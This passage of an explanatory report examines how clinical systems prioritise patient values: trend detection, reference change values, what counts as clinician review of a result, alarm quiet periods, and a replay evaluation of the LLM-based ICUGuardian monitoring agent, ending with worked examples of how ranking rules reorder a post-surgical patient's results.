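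The best length of history seems to depend on the problem being predicted. *Actionwave* (2026), a benchmark for predictions from monitor waveforms, measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with the event than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one dataset, lengthening the history from 5 to 60 minutes raised the AUC for low blood pressure from 0.689 to 0.727 but lowered it slightly for low oxygen saturation, from 0.635 to 0.625.

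Slow drift needs a different method, because each reading may be only a little high. A cumulative sum, which engineers first used for quality control in factories, adds up these small excesses:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*)

alarm if *S*ₙ > *h*

The system subtracts the allowance *k* from every reading, so the sum returns to zero while the patient is stable. In the example below, the patient's baseline heart rate is 70 with a standard deviation of 5, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5.

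| Reading | Heart rate | *z* | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 76 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 77 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 78 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 77 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 79 | 1.8 | 5.4 (alarm) |

None of the six readings reaches two standard deviations above the baseline, and all of them score 0 on NEWS2. The system detects a decrease by keeping a second sum with the signs reversed.

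With these settings, independent readings from a stable patient would cause a false alarm about once every 940 readings. That is about once every five months if the patient is measured every four hours, or once every 16 hours if measured every minute. Readings a minute apart also tend to err in the same direction, which makes false alarms even more frequent. The method also responds slowly. With readings every four hours, the alarm in the table comes 20 hours after the first raised reading.

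### Telling a real laboratory change from noise

A patient may have only one or two earlier results for a blood test, too few to calculate a standard deviation. Laboratories therefore borrow the expected variation from other data. Part of it is analytical: a machine that measures the same sample twice gives slightly different results. The rest is biological, because the level in a stable person's blood fluctuates from day to day. The reference change value (RCV) combines the two to show how far apart two results must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

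RCV = √2 × *Z* × √(*CV*ₐ² + *CV*ᵢ²)

*CV*ₐ and *CV*ᵢ are the analytical and biological variation, each a standard deviation expressed as a percentage of the mean. The formula includes √2 because both results vary. *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%.

Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, makes a good example. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* gives an analytical variation of 2.5% for one laboratory and takes a biological variation of 4.7% from a European study. At 95% confidence:

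RCV = 1.414 × 1.96 × √(2.5² + 4.7²) = 14.8%

By the 99% standard, a change in creatinine must exceed 19.4% to be more than chance would usually produce. Suppose a man's creatinine rises overnight from 70 to 82 µmol/L. Both results are within the normal range for men, roughly 60 to 105, so the record would print both in black. But the rise is 17%, which is more than chance would usually produce by the 95% standard, though not by the 99% one.

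Whether a rise counts as a real change also depends on the laboratory. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* uses higher figures for both kinds of variation and gives a 95% limit of 20.8% for creatinine, so the same rise would count as noise under that limit. Its limits for other parameters range from 3.4% for sodium to 103% for direct bilirubin, a measure of liver function. A system that flagged every change of 20% would therefore miss dangerous shifts in sodium and flag meaningless ones in bilirubin.

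Comparing a result with the patient's own earlier results is most useful for tests that vary much more between people than within one person. The normal range for these tests has to be wide enough to fit everyone, so one person's result can change a lot without leaving it. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of national recommendations for Croatian laboratories, advises using the reference change value for such tests. It also warns that a large change may come from a problem with the sample, so the right response may be to repeat the test.

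A real change can be harmless. A rise in potassium from 3.6 to 4.2 mmol/L is a 17% change, which exceeds the 13.3% limit, but it moves the value towards the middle of the normal range. The more parameters a system checks, the more changes will also exceed their limits by chance. With the 17 tests in the same study and a 95% limit for each, a stable patient would have an average of nearly one false "significant" change per set of results.

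The formula assumes that everyone has the same biological variation, as *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* notes. A laboratory can instead calculate the variation from the patient's own past results. *Prediction interval* gives an invented example in which glucose rises from 4.22 to 5.11 mmol/L. Both values are normal, but the change is significant for that patient. The calculation uses ten earlier results, but most people admitted to hospital won't have that many from when they were well.

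### Unusual decisions rather than unusual values

Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, looked for departures from usual care rather than from the patient's own trend. Their system compares what doctors did for a patient with what doctors did for similar patients in the past, and alerts if the decision was unusual. It evaluates management decisions, not raw values. Most doctors would prescribe a supplement for a very low potassium, so the system alerts only if nobody does.

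The researchers used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients from a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. They cut each record at 8 a.m. every day and summarised the patient's state at that point. The summary includes trends: for each numerical blood test, it contains the slope between the last two results and the distance of the latest from the first, the lowest and the highest. For each laboratory test and drug, a model then estimated how likely doctors were to order it over the next 24 hours for a patient in that state. The anomaly score for a decision *y* in state *x* is:

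anomaly = 1 − *P*(*y* | *x*)

If 95% of similar patients receive a drug and this patient doesn't, the probability of the omission is 0.05 and the anomaly score is 0.95. The system repeats the calculation with the next morning's data and uses the lower of the two scores, so it doesn't issue an alert if the new data explain the omission.

This only works if the reason for the decision is in the data. In one case, the system recommended continuing heparin, which prevents clots, for a patient who had gone back to surgery because of persistent bleeding. The bleeding was recorded in the doctors' written notes, which the system didn't use. In a better case, the system detected that a patient's prescription for thyroid hormone had run out after a week and nobody had renewed it.

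Fifteen doctors reviewed 222 alerts, three doctors to each. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought so.

| Type of alert | Alerts reviewed | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test not ordered | 101 | 66% |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 66 | 49% |
| Drug not given | 55 | 40% |
| All | 222 | 55% |

Precision rose from 25% for the lowest alert scores to 66% for the highest. The overall figure of 55% probably overstates the system's precision, because Hauskrecht and colleagues picked the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates and favoured those with high scores. The doctors were also reviewing old cases, so the alerts didn't interrupt other work. Any two reviewers in the same group agreed on only 59% to 80% of the alerts, so whether an alert counted as "useful" depended somewhat on who reviewed it. The study didn't measure recall.

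The method can't detect mistakes that doctors at a hospital routinely make, even with more data. It counts those mistakes as normal and a doctor who avoids them as an outlier.

### How much trends add to current values

Trends usually improve predictions, but often only slightly once a model has the current values. *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration* (Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, 2016) is the largest comparison, with 269,999 admissions to five hospitals. The outcome was cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death. Current vital signs alone gave an AUC of 0.74, and adding trends raised it to 0.78.

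Some ways of measuring a trend worked better than others. The slope added 0.013 on average and the lowest value added 0.012. The change since the previous reading made predictions slightly worse, by 0.002, perhaps because one careless measurement can create or hide a change. Trends in systolic blood pressure helped most, adding 0.05.

Studies of more specialised measurements had similar results. In *Cerebral perfusion pressure trajectories and cumulative exposure metrics predict in-hospital mortality* (2026), adding the trajectory of the pressure that drives blood through the brain raised the AUC for predicting death after brain injury from 0.759 to 0.773. *Association between dynamic estimated plasma volume trajectories and acute kidney injury* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.003 for predicting kidney injury after heart bypass surgery. Blood gas trajectories produced larger gains, of 0.036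 to 0.055, in a separate group of patients in *Dynamic prognostic prediction in sepsis using longitudinal blood gas trajectories* (2026), but the gain in the original group was uncertain.

*72-hour SOFA changes and risk stratification for invasive mechanical ventilation* (2026) reports a much larger gain. Its model for pneumonia patients improved from 0.741 to 0.850 when it included the three-day change in SOFA, a score of organ failure. SOFA gives its highest breathing scores only to patients on respiratory support, so if some patients went onto a ventilator during those three days, the rise in their scores partly reflects the event the model is meant to predict.

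Newer warning scores also use trends, but their contribution is harder to isolate. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, tested a model on 2,625 patients at a hospital in Wigan, England. They defined deterioration as transfer to intensive or high-dependency care, or death in hospital. The model's red alert had a precision of 60% and a recall of 14%. NEWS2 had a precision of 16% and a recall of 38% at its emergency threshold of 7. At a threshold of 9, it had a precision of 23% and a recall of 18%, which is a fairer comparison because the recall is similar to the model's.

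That is a big improvement, but the model also uses blood tests, age and frailty, and its only listed trend predictor is the 12-hour change in NEWS2. The test period included only 86 deteriorations. When Joshi and colleagues extended it to September 2025, the red alert's precision fell to 39%. Riccalton and colleagues found three studies that added trend data to NEWS2, and its predictions improved in all three. One added only the highest score from the previous 24 hours.

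*Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds* (Aagaard, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) studied patients wearing wireless sensors on Danish wards. For patients who had a serious complication, it compared the 12 hours of readings before the complication with the 12 hours before those. The time a vital sign spent beyond any given limit distinguished the two periods no better than chance, with AUCs close to 0.50.

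This doesn't prove that trends are useless, because the study included complications up to 30 days after monitoring ended, so the "last 12 hours" could be long before the event. It also counted minutes beyond fixed limits and didn't calculate slopes. Still, the final hours of recording looked no worse than the earlier ones on this measure, though patients and their doctors might reasonably have expected them to.

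A hospital can also show doctors the trend and let them interpret it. Yang, Galvagno and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Continuous Real-Time Vital Signs Viewer for Intensive Care Units*, showed doctors up to 72 hours of a patient's vital signs for up to a minute, after the doctors had assessed the patient. In 12.3% of 908 assessments, the doctors changed their opinion of whether the patient had improved or got worse over the past day. In 10.1%, they planned some change in care, most often to medication. The researchers didn't check whether the new plans were better.

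### Hard cases for the trend criterion

**Some patients are already ill when their baseline is taken.** *Impact of dynamic parameter of trends in vital signs* (Tanii, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) compared 54 cases of unexpected cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care at a Japanese hospital with 3,116 patients who went home. Each patient's baseline came from 24 to 48 hours before the event or discharge. The patients who later deteriorated already had a median baseline heart rate of 92 beats per minute, compared with 73 for the others. In the last eight hours before the event, their median reached 104. The median rise from their own baselines was only 10, but 104 is 31 above the median baseline of the patients who went home.

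Tanii and colleagues found that baseline blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate gave an AUC of 0.85, which rose to 0.92 when they added the change in breathing rate. But a baseline plus the change equals the current value, and the current values alone gave an AUC of 0.93. The study therefore showed that recent readings are better than old ones, not that a trend adds anything to recent readings.

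One way to recognise a departure is to compare the patient's readings with a baseline from before the illness. *Using Patient-Held Devices to Measure Variations in Resting Heart Rate* explores whether emergency patients' own devices could supply one. Such a baseline isn't enough after major surgery, which can raise the heart rate for days even in patients who recover well. *Vital signs during complication-free recovery after major surgery* questions the assumption that every departure from normal after an operation is harmful.

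**A slow decline can be missed when the baseline moves with it.** Suppose a man's creatinine is 70, 78, 87 and 97 µmol/L on four successive days. Each rise is under 12%, so none reaches the 14.8% limit if the system compares each result only with the one before. The total rise is 39%, but the last result is still in the normal range.

The same thing happens with vital signs if the baseline is a running average. Let the system move the baseline a fraction *λ* of the way towards each new reading. If the readings rise by *d* each time, the gap between a new reading and the baseline levels off at:

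gap = *d* / *λ*

If *λ* is 0.2 and the breathing rate rises by half a breath per minute at each reading, the gap between the reading and the baseline never exceeds 2.5 breaths per minute. An alarm set at 4 breaths per minute above baseline would stay silent while the rate rose from 16 to 26 over 20 readings, or a little more than three days at four-hourly intervals.

Joshi and colleagues count their model's evolving baseline as an advantage, because it stops repeated alerts for a patient who always breathes fast. But a baseline that adapts quickly to a harmless abnormality also adapts quickly to a dangerous one. A second, fixed reference helps, such as the first or lowest value of the stay, or a cumulative sum whose baseline doesn't move.

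**There are too few readings.** Tanii and colleagues excluded 102 of 161 events because the records didn't contain enough data to calculate a change. Under NEWS2, a patient who seems well, with a score of 0, may go 12 hours between measurements, so the system has the least data on the patients whose decline only a trend could reveal.

Filling in missing values can distort a trend. If a system carries an old value forward, as eCARTv5 does, the trend looks flat even though nobody has taken a new measurement. If it fills in a normal value instead, the first real result can look like a sudden jump. Joshi and colleagues filled in normal values for a blood test of heart strain that was missing 92% of the time, but their model avoids this problem because it doesn't use a trend for that test.

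How often staff take measurements is also informative. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), a model that used only the hour of the patient's stay and the number of measurements had an AUC of 0.761, and adding the clinical values raised it only to 0.779. A model that uses many readings may therefore perform well partly because nurses take more of them when they are worried about a patient.

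**Treatment can cause a change or hide one.** A beta blocker slows the heart, and a system that records only the heart rate can't distinguish this from a failing conduction system. Missing a deterioration that treatment hides is more dangerous. A patient's oxygen saturation may stay at 95% all day because nurses have raised the oxygen supply from 2 to 10 litres a minute. The saturation has no slope and its *z* is 0, but the patient's lungs are failing. Riccalton and colleagues cite a hospital study of cardiac arrests preceded by abnormalities that NEWS2 didn't detect. Half of those abnormalities involved a new or increasing need for oxygen.

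Sedatives and drugs that raise blood pressure can hide a decline in the same way, as *Investigating the Predictive Power of the National Early Warning Score* notes for intensive care. A system can allow for this by tracking the dose as well as the vital sign, because a steady blood pressure on a rising dose is a worsening trend. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* suggests predicting when a patient will need an intervention, since a successful intervention can prevent the event that most models are built to predict.

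## What should change once a clinician has seen a value?

It makes sense to lower an abnormal value's priority once a clinician has dealt with it. If every abnormal value kept its priority until it returned to normal, the top of a patient's record would soon fill up with problems the doctors already know about, like the surgical patient's potassium of 3.3 mmol/L. But it is hard to tell when a clinician has dealt with a value, because the clicks, orders and times that software records don't prove that anyone has thought about the result.

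### Five states that software may merge

A result can pass through five states between the laboratory and the treatment. The system's record of these states, called the review state, may be only a single mark such as "done".

| State | What has happened | What software can record | Why lowering the priority may be a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The result has reached a record, a phone or a ward | When it arrived | Nobody has looked, or it went to the wrong person |
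| Opened | Someone has had it on a screen | Who opened the page, and when | They were looking for something else on the same page |
| Acknowledged | Someone has pressed a button to confirm receipt | Who pressed it, and when | They only wanted to clear the message |
| Understood | A clinician has grasped what it means for this patient | Nothing directly | They took a dangerous value for a harmless one |
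| Acted on | Someone has ordered a test or started a treatment | The order, and whether a nurse carried it out | The treatment isn't working |

The states don't always occur in this order. Davids, Zemlin and Kruger (2024), in *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting*, reviewed the files of 120 patients at a Cape Town hospital who had critical results, meaning results that suggest immediate danger. In 82 cases the result didn't change the patient's treatment. In 65 of the 120 cases, doctors had used a bedside test, such as a blood gas, and had already started treatment. The bedside devices didn't send their readings to the laboratory system. A system that waited for someone to open the laboratory result would have kept these patients at the top of the list for a problem their doctors were already treating.

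### How often results go unreviewed

Some laboratory results never reach the team that ordered them. *Therapeutic turnaround times for common laboratory tests in a tertiary hospital* tracked several hundred laboratory orders at a Kenyan hospital in 2018. In 62 cases, about one in seven, the team never got a result. In 20 cases the laboratory had done the analysis, but staff either didn't print the result or printed it and then lost it. Software that counted a finished analysis as a delivered result would have recorded all 20 as delivered.

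Other critical results go to the wrong person. An earlier audit at the Cape Town hospital, which Davids and colleagues cite, found that the treating doctor received only 12.7% of critical results. The rest went to ward staff such as nurses or clerks. In *Push notifications for critical labs results*, an intensive care pilot, laboratory technicians blamed slow calls on reaching the wrong clinician or waiting for someone to ring back. The pilot sent results to clinicians' phones and showed each acknowledgement in the laboratory's queue, so technicians could see which results still needed a call.

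The largest count of unopened results comes from a hospital in Taunton, England. In *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting*, Challen, Tsaneva-Atanasova and colleagues (2020) studied 1.77 million abnormal blood results from 2014 to 2017. Clinicians took a median of 90 minutes to open a result, and 6.1% were still unopened on the system after 30 days. The unopened share was just under 10% for results released on Friday afternoon. It was about 4 percentage points higher for results first filed under a different patient identifier, often a temporary duplicate record, than for other results. Staff read an unknown number of the unopened results on paper, so if every opened result was read, at most 6.1% went unread.

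Clinicians in Taunton could also open a grid with all of a patient's latest results. The software logged that someone had opened the grid, but not which results they read, so Challen and colleagues assumed that they had reviewed everything from the preceding 24 hours. This assumption is reasonable in a study of a whole hospital, but a system that used it to rank results would demote a dangerous potassium result when someone had opened the grid only to check haemoglobin.

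In *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) analysed all 53,639 critical values with complete records at a large Chinese hospital in 2023. Staff acknowledged them in a median of 35 seconds and missed the 15-minute target for 5.4% overall and 9.5% in the emergency department. The quickest acknowledgement took one second, which is hardly long enough to read the report. The study has no data on treatment, so it doesn't show how quickly staff helped the patients. In Cape Town, clinicians opened only 68.6% of 2,451 critical results on the laboratory system within 24 hours, although the researchers had expected this to take about four hours. The laboratory telephoned most of these results to the wards, so some of the unopened ones had probably reached someone.

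The best evidence against treating acknowledgement as follow-up comes from outpatient clinics for US veterans. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues (2011) summarise their earlier work on more than 2,500 alerts about abnormal results. Clinicians didn't acknowledge 10.2% of the laboratory alerts, and about 7% of abnormal laboratory results had no timely follow-up at 30 days. Acknowledgement was not significantly related to follow-up. For imaging results, HealthExec's news article *AIM* reports that clinicians failed to follow up 7.3% of the alerts they had acknowledged and 9.7% of those they hadn't. A system that dropped every acknowledged alert would therefore have dropped most of the alerts that clinicians failed to follow up.

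Published rates of missed follow-up vary so much that a single rate means little without its definition. *Critical Test Result Recall Supporting System (CTR RSS) Improves Follow-Up among Patients* cites reviews in which staff failed to follow up results for 20–62% of inpatients and up to 75% of emergency patients. Challen and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% to 22.9% of inpatient admissions. Some studies count patients and others count results, and the meaning of "follow-up" can range from opening a page to changing a treatment.

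It is also hard to show how much harm the delays do. Ong, Magrabi and Coiera (2018), in *Delay in reviewing test results prolongs hospital length of stay*, linked slower reading of laboratory results to longer stays among 5,804 inpatients in Sydney. But they added up the reading time over each patient's whole stay, and patients who stay longer have more tests to read, so the link could run in either direction. In the survey *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, almost a third of primary care clinicians for US veterans recalled at least one patient in the previous two weeks for whom a missed result had caused a clinically important delay in treatment. This is more direct evidence of harm, though it relies on memory.

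### Whose review counts after a change of shift?

*Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* begins with a child who reported pain when urinating the night before going home. The night doctor ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child didn't know about it. The culture grew bacteria, and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child came back with a severe infection that had spread from the urinary tract, and needed intensive care before recovering fully. At the same institution, inpatient clinicians took an average of 8.4 days to mark a result as "done", and departmental averages ranged from 0.4 to 44 days.

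In that case the result arrived after the doctor who wanted it had left. A shared review mark creates a different risk. Suppose a night doctor opens a low haemoglobin result ten minutes before going home, means to mention it at handover and forgets. If the system then lowers the result's priority for everyone, the day team will see it in ordinary type, with a mark suggesting that a colleague has dealt with it.

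Separate marks for each clinician avoid this but bring back the clutter, because every doctor and nurse has to clear the same result. They may also make each clinician feel less responsible for acting on it. According to HealthExec, clinicians were less likely to follow up an imaging alert in time when more than one of them had received it, perhaps because each assumed that another would act.

At the start of a shift, it is better to bring back only the problems that are still open, and to attach each one to the person now responsible for the patient. To do this, the system needs the staff rota as well as the result. Resetting every mark isn't practical, because handovers are already too short to cover every new item.

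Clinicians also need a way to find a value again after its priority has fallen. In Hysong and colleagues' focus groups, primary care clinicians complained that they couldn't easily retrieve an alert after processing it, and that the software couldn't remind them to check on a patient later. Some deliberately left their own notes unsigned so that the system would keep sending them alerts about those notes.

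### Silencing, latching and quiet periods

Bedside monitors have cruder ways to handle a clinician's review. The clinician can silence an alarm, pause all of a bed's alarms or switch one off. In a typical sequence from the log that Sowan and colleagues published from the Texas intensive care unit, someone resumed all alarms at one bed. Twenty seconds later, an alarm sounded because a pressure in the lung artery was 18 against a limit of 16, and two seconds later someone paused all the alarms again. The pressure was barely over its limit, but the pause also covered alarms for far more dangerous problems.

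Each of these log entries records the time, the bed and the action, but not who pressed the button, which alarm they meant to silence or whether they examined the patient. Silencing an alarm is at most an acknowledgement, and often the person only wanted the noise to stop.

A non-latching alarm stops as soon as the value is back within its limits, while a latching alarm continues until someone responds. If a patient's oxygen saturation falls to 70% for seven seconds, a nurse who reaches the bed half a minute later will find a normal number and, with a non-latching alarm, no sign of what happened. Latching preserves evidence of the event, but it adds noise and button-pressing for events that are already over. One compromise is to latch the message on the screen and let the sound stop.

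Prediction systems often use a fixed quiet period, during which they send no further alerts about the same patient or problem. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, described such a system in April 2026. Every 20 minutes, a model recalculates the risk that each patient on Duke's intermediate care units will deteriorate within 12 hours. If the risk is above a threshold, the system pages a nurse and silences all notifications about that patient for six hours. The hospital lengthened the quiet period from four hours with help from the nurses who receive the pages.

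The snooze begins when the system sends the page, whether or not a clinician has read it. The patient's risk can keep rising through the next 17 recalculations without a second page, and DIHI describes no exception for a patient who gets worse. The snooze lasts six hours, half the period that the prediction covers.

At Duke Raleigh Hospital, a nurse who receives a page reviews the record, examines the patient, writes a note and adds the patient to a list for rounds over the next 24 hours. The quiet period is fairly safe if this happens every time, because someone is watching the patient. But the quiet period still applies if the nurse is busy with an emergency and misses the page. The hospital's team is comparing the number of pages with the number of notes, which should show how often a page leads to a documented assessment.

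### ICUGuardian: alerting again only if the patient gets worse

A system can stop alerting while a problem is stable and alert again if it worsens, rather than after a fixed time. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ICUGuardian, which combines this rule with a large language model. ICUGuardian reassesses an intensive care patient every hour and sends alerts. It divides the work among five agents, which run the same model with different instructions. They plan the monitoring, update the patient's state, propose alerts, answer clinicians' questions and write summaries.

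The agents share a memory with five parts:

- The monitoring plan sets out what to watch for and which findings would justify an alert. The system writes it at the start, using clinical guidelines, and then locks it.
- The patient state contains a summary for each organ system, the trend of each parameter, and the start and stop times of treatments.
- The alert history records when each problem began, resolved or came back, and which alerts the system sent.
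- The question history stores clinicians' questions and the answers.
- A summary of the patient's course is added every 12 hours.

ICUGuardian keeps alerts separate from patient data, which prevents the model from later treating its own warning as a confirmed event. But its memory doesn't record whether a clinician opened, acknowledged or understood an alert. It lowers priority based on the alerts it has sent and the patient's condition, whether or not anyone has read those alerts.

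The language model proposes each alert, and a fixed program decides whether to send it:

1. If the alert warns that the patient may need a treatment and that treatment is already running, the program withholds it.
2. If the patient has no unresolved episode of the same problem, the program sends it.
3. If there is an unresolved episode, the program sends the alert only if new evidence has arrived since the last one and the patient has got worse.

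In one example, a patient's mean arterial pressure fell to 64 mm Hg and ICUGuardian sent an alert for low blood pressure. The pressure recovered to 67 and then fell to 60. The patient was no longer receiving noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. ICUGuardian warned that the patient might need it again, 79 minutes before the recorded restart.

The instructions to the model also guard against closing a problem too early. One normal reading isn't enough to establish recovery, and a running treatment doesn't mean that the problem is over. This matters because, after the program's first step, the system won't warn that a patient needs a drug like noradrenaline if the patient is already on it, even when their blood pressure keeps falling. A separate alert has to warn clinicians about the falling pressure.

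### What the replay found

Yang and colleagues tested ICUGuardian on the records of 100 past intensive care stays from three US databases. A simulated clock moved forward an hour at a time, for 7,742 steps in total, and at each step the system could use only records dated up to that hour.

The comparison included a threshold rule that sent an alert every hour a criterion was met, and the same rule with a 12-hour quiet period for each criterion. It also included the same language model, Qwen3.5, working as a single agent that could keep notes but didn't have ICUGuardian's memory or its program for repeat alerts. Multi-organ deterioration covered rising organ failure scores, sepsis and kidney injury, with 175 events in 50 of the 100 stays. The 206 single-parameter events, such as a potassium above 6 mmol/L, came from all 100 stays.

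| Method | Multi-organ: recall | Multi-organ: precision | Multi-organ: alerts per event detected | Single parameter: recall | Single parameter: precision | Single parameter: alerts per event detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 84.6% | 2.2% | 45.3 | 71.8% | 5.5% | 18.3 |
| Threshold rule, 12-hour quiet period | 69.7% | 17.1% | 5.9 | 70.9% | 35.7% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5 alone | 13.1% | 10.1% | 9.9 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 7.3 |
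| ICUGuardian | 71.4% | 39.2% | 2.6 | 97.6% | 85.9% | 1.2 |

For single parameters, the quiet period cut alerts by 85%, and the rule detected only two fewer events. For multi-organ deterioration, it detected 26 fewer. Part of the reason may be that an alert counted only if it came within two hours of the event. An alert that came too early would have started the quiet period and blocked a later one that would have counted.

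The researchers chose 12 hours after trying periods of 2, 4, 6 and 12 hours on a separate set of 20 stays. They compared the periods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall but does not account for how dangerous a missed event is. The score improved with each increase up to 12 hours, the longest period they tried.

ICUGuardian's recall for multi-organ deterioration was statistically indistinguishable from that of the rule with the quiet period, but it issued fewer than half as many alerts. The plain threshold rule detected 23 more events than ICUGuardian but issued 6,391 more alerts, or about 278 for each extra event. Few wards would accept that many, though the patients who had those 23 events might think the extra alerts worthwhile.

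ICUGuardian was also tested on predicting 61 new treatments: drugs to raise blood pressure, mechanical ventilation, continuous dialysis and blood products. It predicted 48 of them and issued 271 alerts. Qwen3.5 alone predicted 25 and issued 876 alerts.

In a further experiment on the 50 stays from one database, the researchers removed the program that withholds repeat alerts and gave the language model written instructions about repeats instead. Single-parameter alerts rose from 76 to 237 as the model repeated alerts it should have withheld, while recall for multi-organ deterioration fell from 71.4% to 48.0%. This is a good reason to leave the decision about repeats to ordinary code.

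### What ICUGuardian missed, and what a replay can't test

ICUGuardian missed 13 of the 61 treatments. In seven cases it had recorded the abnormality but classified the patient as not yet meeting the criteria. For example, it detected that one patient's blood wasn't clotting properly but gave no warning of a plasma transfusion, because the record didn't mention active bleeding. Three misses came from inconsistencies in the patient state or the alert decision, and two from unclear event times or the matching method. In the remaining case, the program withheld the alert as a repeat of one it had already sent. One in 61 is a low rate, but the case shows how a rule for lowering priority can cause harm.

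The rule also let through 41 duplicates among the 319 multi-organ alerts. Of the 271 treatment alerts, 195 had no matching treatment that counted as an event. Some of these alerts may still have been reasonable, since many coincided with a relevant abnormality.

Three intensive care doctors reviewed the timing of 46 alerts and judged it appropriate in 82.6% of their assessments. The alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment. But the researchers paired each alert with a treatment the patient received, so these results don't apply to alerts that no treatment followed. The same doctors asked ICUGuardian 207 questions, rated 93.7% of the answers usable and flagged 2.4% for safety concerns.

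The precision figures are probably too high for everyday use, because the researchers favoured stays with about six events each. In two of the three databases, laboratory results were listed under the time staff took the sample, so every method could use a result before the real doctors had it. This makes the alerts look earlier than they would be on a ward. The replay also left out doctors' written notes and anything staff noticed at the bedside but didn't record.

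The biggest limitation is that nobody received these alerts while the patients were in hospital, so nobody could ignore one, misread it or treat the patient sooner because of it. The replay can show that ICUGuardian sends fewer repeats, but not whether a single alert is enough when the nurse who gets it is busy with someone else.

### What a safe rule would need

To lower a value's priority safely, a system needs to record who is responsible for the value, what they decided, whether staff carried it out, when to check again and what would count as getting worse.

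Suppose the surgical patient's doctor prescribed the potassium supplement at 10:00 and ordered a repeat test for 16:00. The system could then move the potassium result of 3.3 down the list until then. A new result of 2.9 would start with full priority, because the doctor had reviewed only the earlier one. The 3.3 would return to the top if the nurse hadn't given the supplement, if there was no new result by 16:00, or if the doctor went off duty and nobody had taken over. It should also return if the patient developed an irregular heartbeat, which makes low potassium more dangerous even when the level hasn't changed.

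The time limit has to match how quickly the patient could be harmed. Six hours may be reasonable for a mildly low potassium that a doctor is already treating, but it is far too long for a falling oxygen saturation.

Existing systems have some of these parts. Duke's snooze uses only the time since the last page. ICUGuardian tracks treatment and worsening, but not who has read the alert. AlertWatch AC can detect an overdue test.

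No system can directly record whether a clinician has understood a value. The nearest substitute is to ask the clinician for a plan and a time to check again, which takes more thought than pressing a button but also more time. One clinician in the veterans' focus groups already spent two to three minutes on each of 60 to 70 alerts a day, or two to three and a half hours in total. A hospital could therefore ask for a plan only for the few values that suggest a patient might be seriously harmed before anyone looked again.

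## How are the criteria combined to choose what is displayed?

Ranking the same patient's values by threat to life, departure from trend or past review can put a different value at the top of the screen each time. In an invented example, a man had bowel surgery two days ago, a nurse has just charted his vital signs, and the laboratory has sent two blood results.

| Parameter | Latest value | Background | NEWS2 points |
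|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 108 beats per minute | Baseline 76, standard deviation 5 | 1 |
| Breathing rate | 21 breaths per minute | | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mm Hg | Usually 145 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% on air | | 1 |
| Temperature | 37.8 °C | | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | | 0 |
| Potassium | 6.4 mmol/L | A doctor has acknowledged it and started treatment | Not included |
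| Lactate | 2.9 mmol/L | Nobody has opened the result | Not included |

His NEWS2 total is 5, so the nurse has to request an urgent assessment. The doctor can't tell from the total which value to look at first, and the total doesn't include blood results or anything in the "Background" column.

Ranking the values by threat to life puts the potassium first, because a level that high can stop the heart. Ranking them by trend puts the heart rate first, because it is (108 − 76) / 5, or 6.4, standard deviations above his baseline. Ranking them by whether anyone has reviewed them puts the lactate first, because it is the only value nobody has seen.

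A surgeon would read the values together. A fast heart rate, falling blood pressure, quick breathing and raised lactate two days after bowel surgery suggest that the join in the bowel is leaking or that the patient is bleeding. The potassium may be part of the same problem, since kidneys that are working poorly retain it. None of his vital signs would look alarming alone, so a screen that highlights only one or two values could easily leave out those that point to a leak or bleeding.

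### Three rules, several orders

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only the potassium, heart rate and lactate could appear at the top of the screen, and a designer has scored each from 0 to 1 on the three criteria. The scores are invented.

| Parameter | Threat | Trend | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Lactate | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |

The potassium has a low trend score because it was already high yesterday. The lactate scores 0 for trend because there is no earlier result to compare it with, so a value with no known trend is scored as if it were steady. For review, a value scores 0 if a doctor is treating it, 0.5 if only the nurse has seen it, and 1 if nobody has seen it.

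The simplest rule is a strict order of criteria. The system sorts by threat and uses the other criteria only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second:

Measurements are ranked by threat score, with the highest first. If two measurements have the same threat score, the one with the higher trend score ranks higher. If their trend scores are also equal, the one with the higher review score ranks higher.

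Exact scores rarely tie, so ranking by them would mean the second and third criteria almost never affected the order. Designers therefore sort values into bands. If a potassium above 6.0 counts as a high threat and the other two values as medium, the order is potassium, heart rate, lactate. The lactate comes last even though nobody has read it, because the second criterion places the heart rate above it before the review criterion is applied.

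The band limits can determine the order. If the hospital started the high band at 6.5, the potassium of 6.4 would fall into the medium band and the order would become heart rate, potassium, lactate. The potassium would miss the high band by 0.1 mmol/L, which is well within the ordinary variation of a potassium test.

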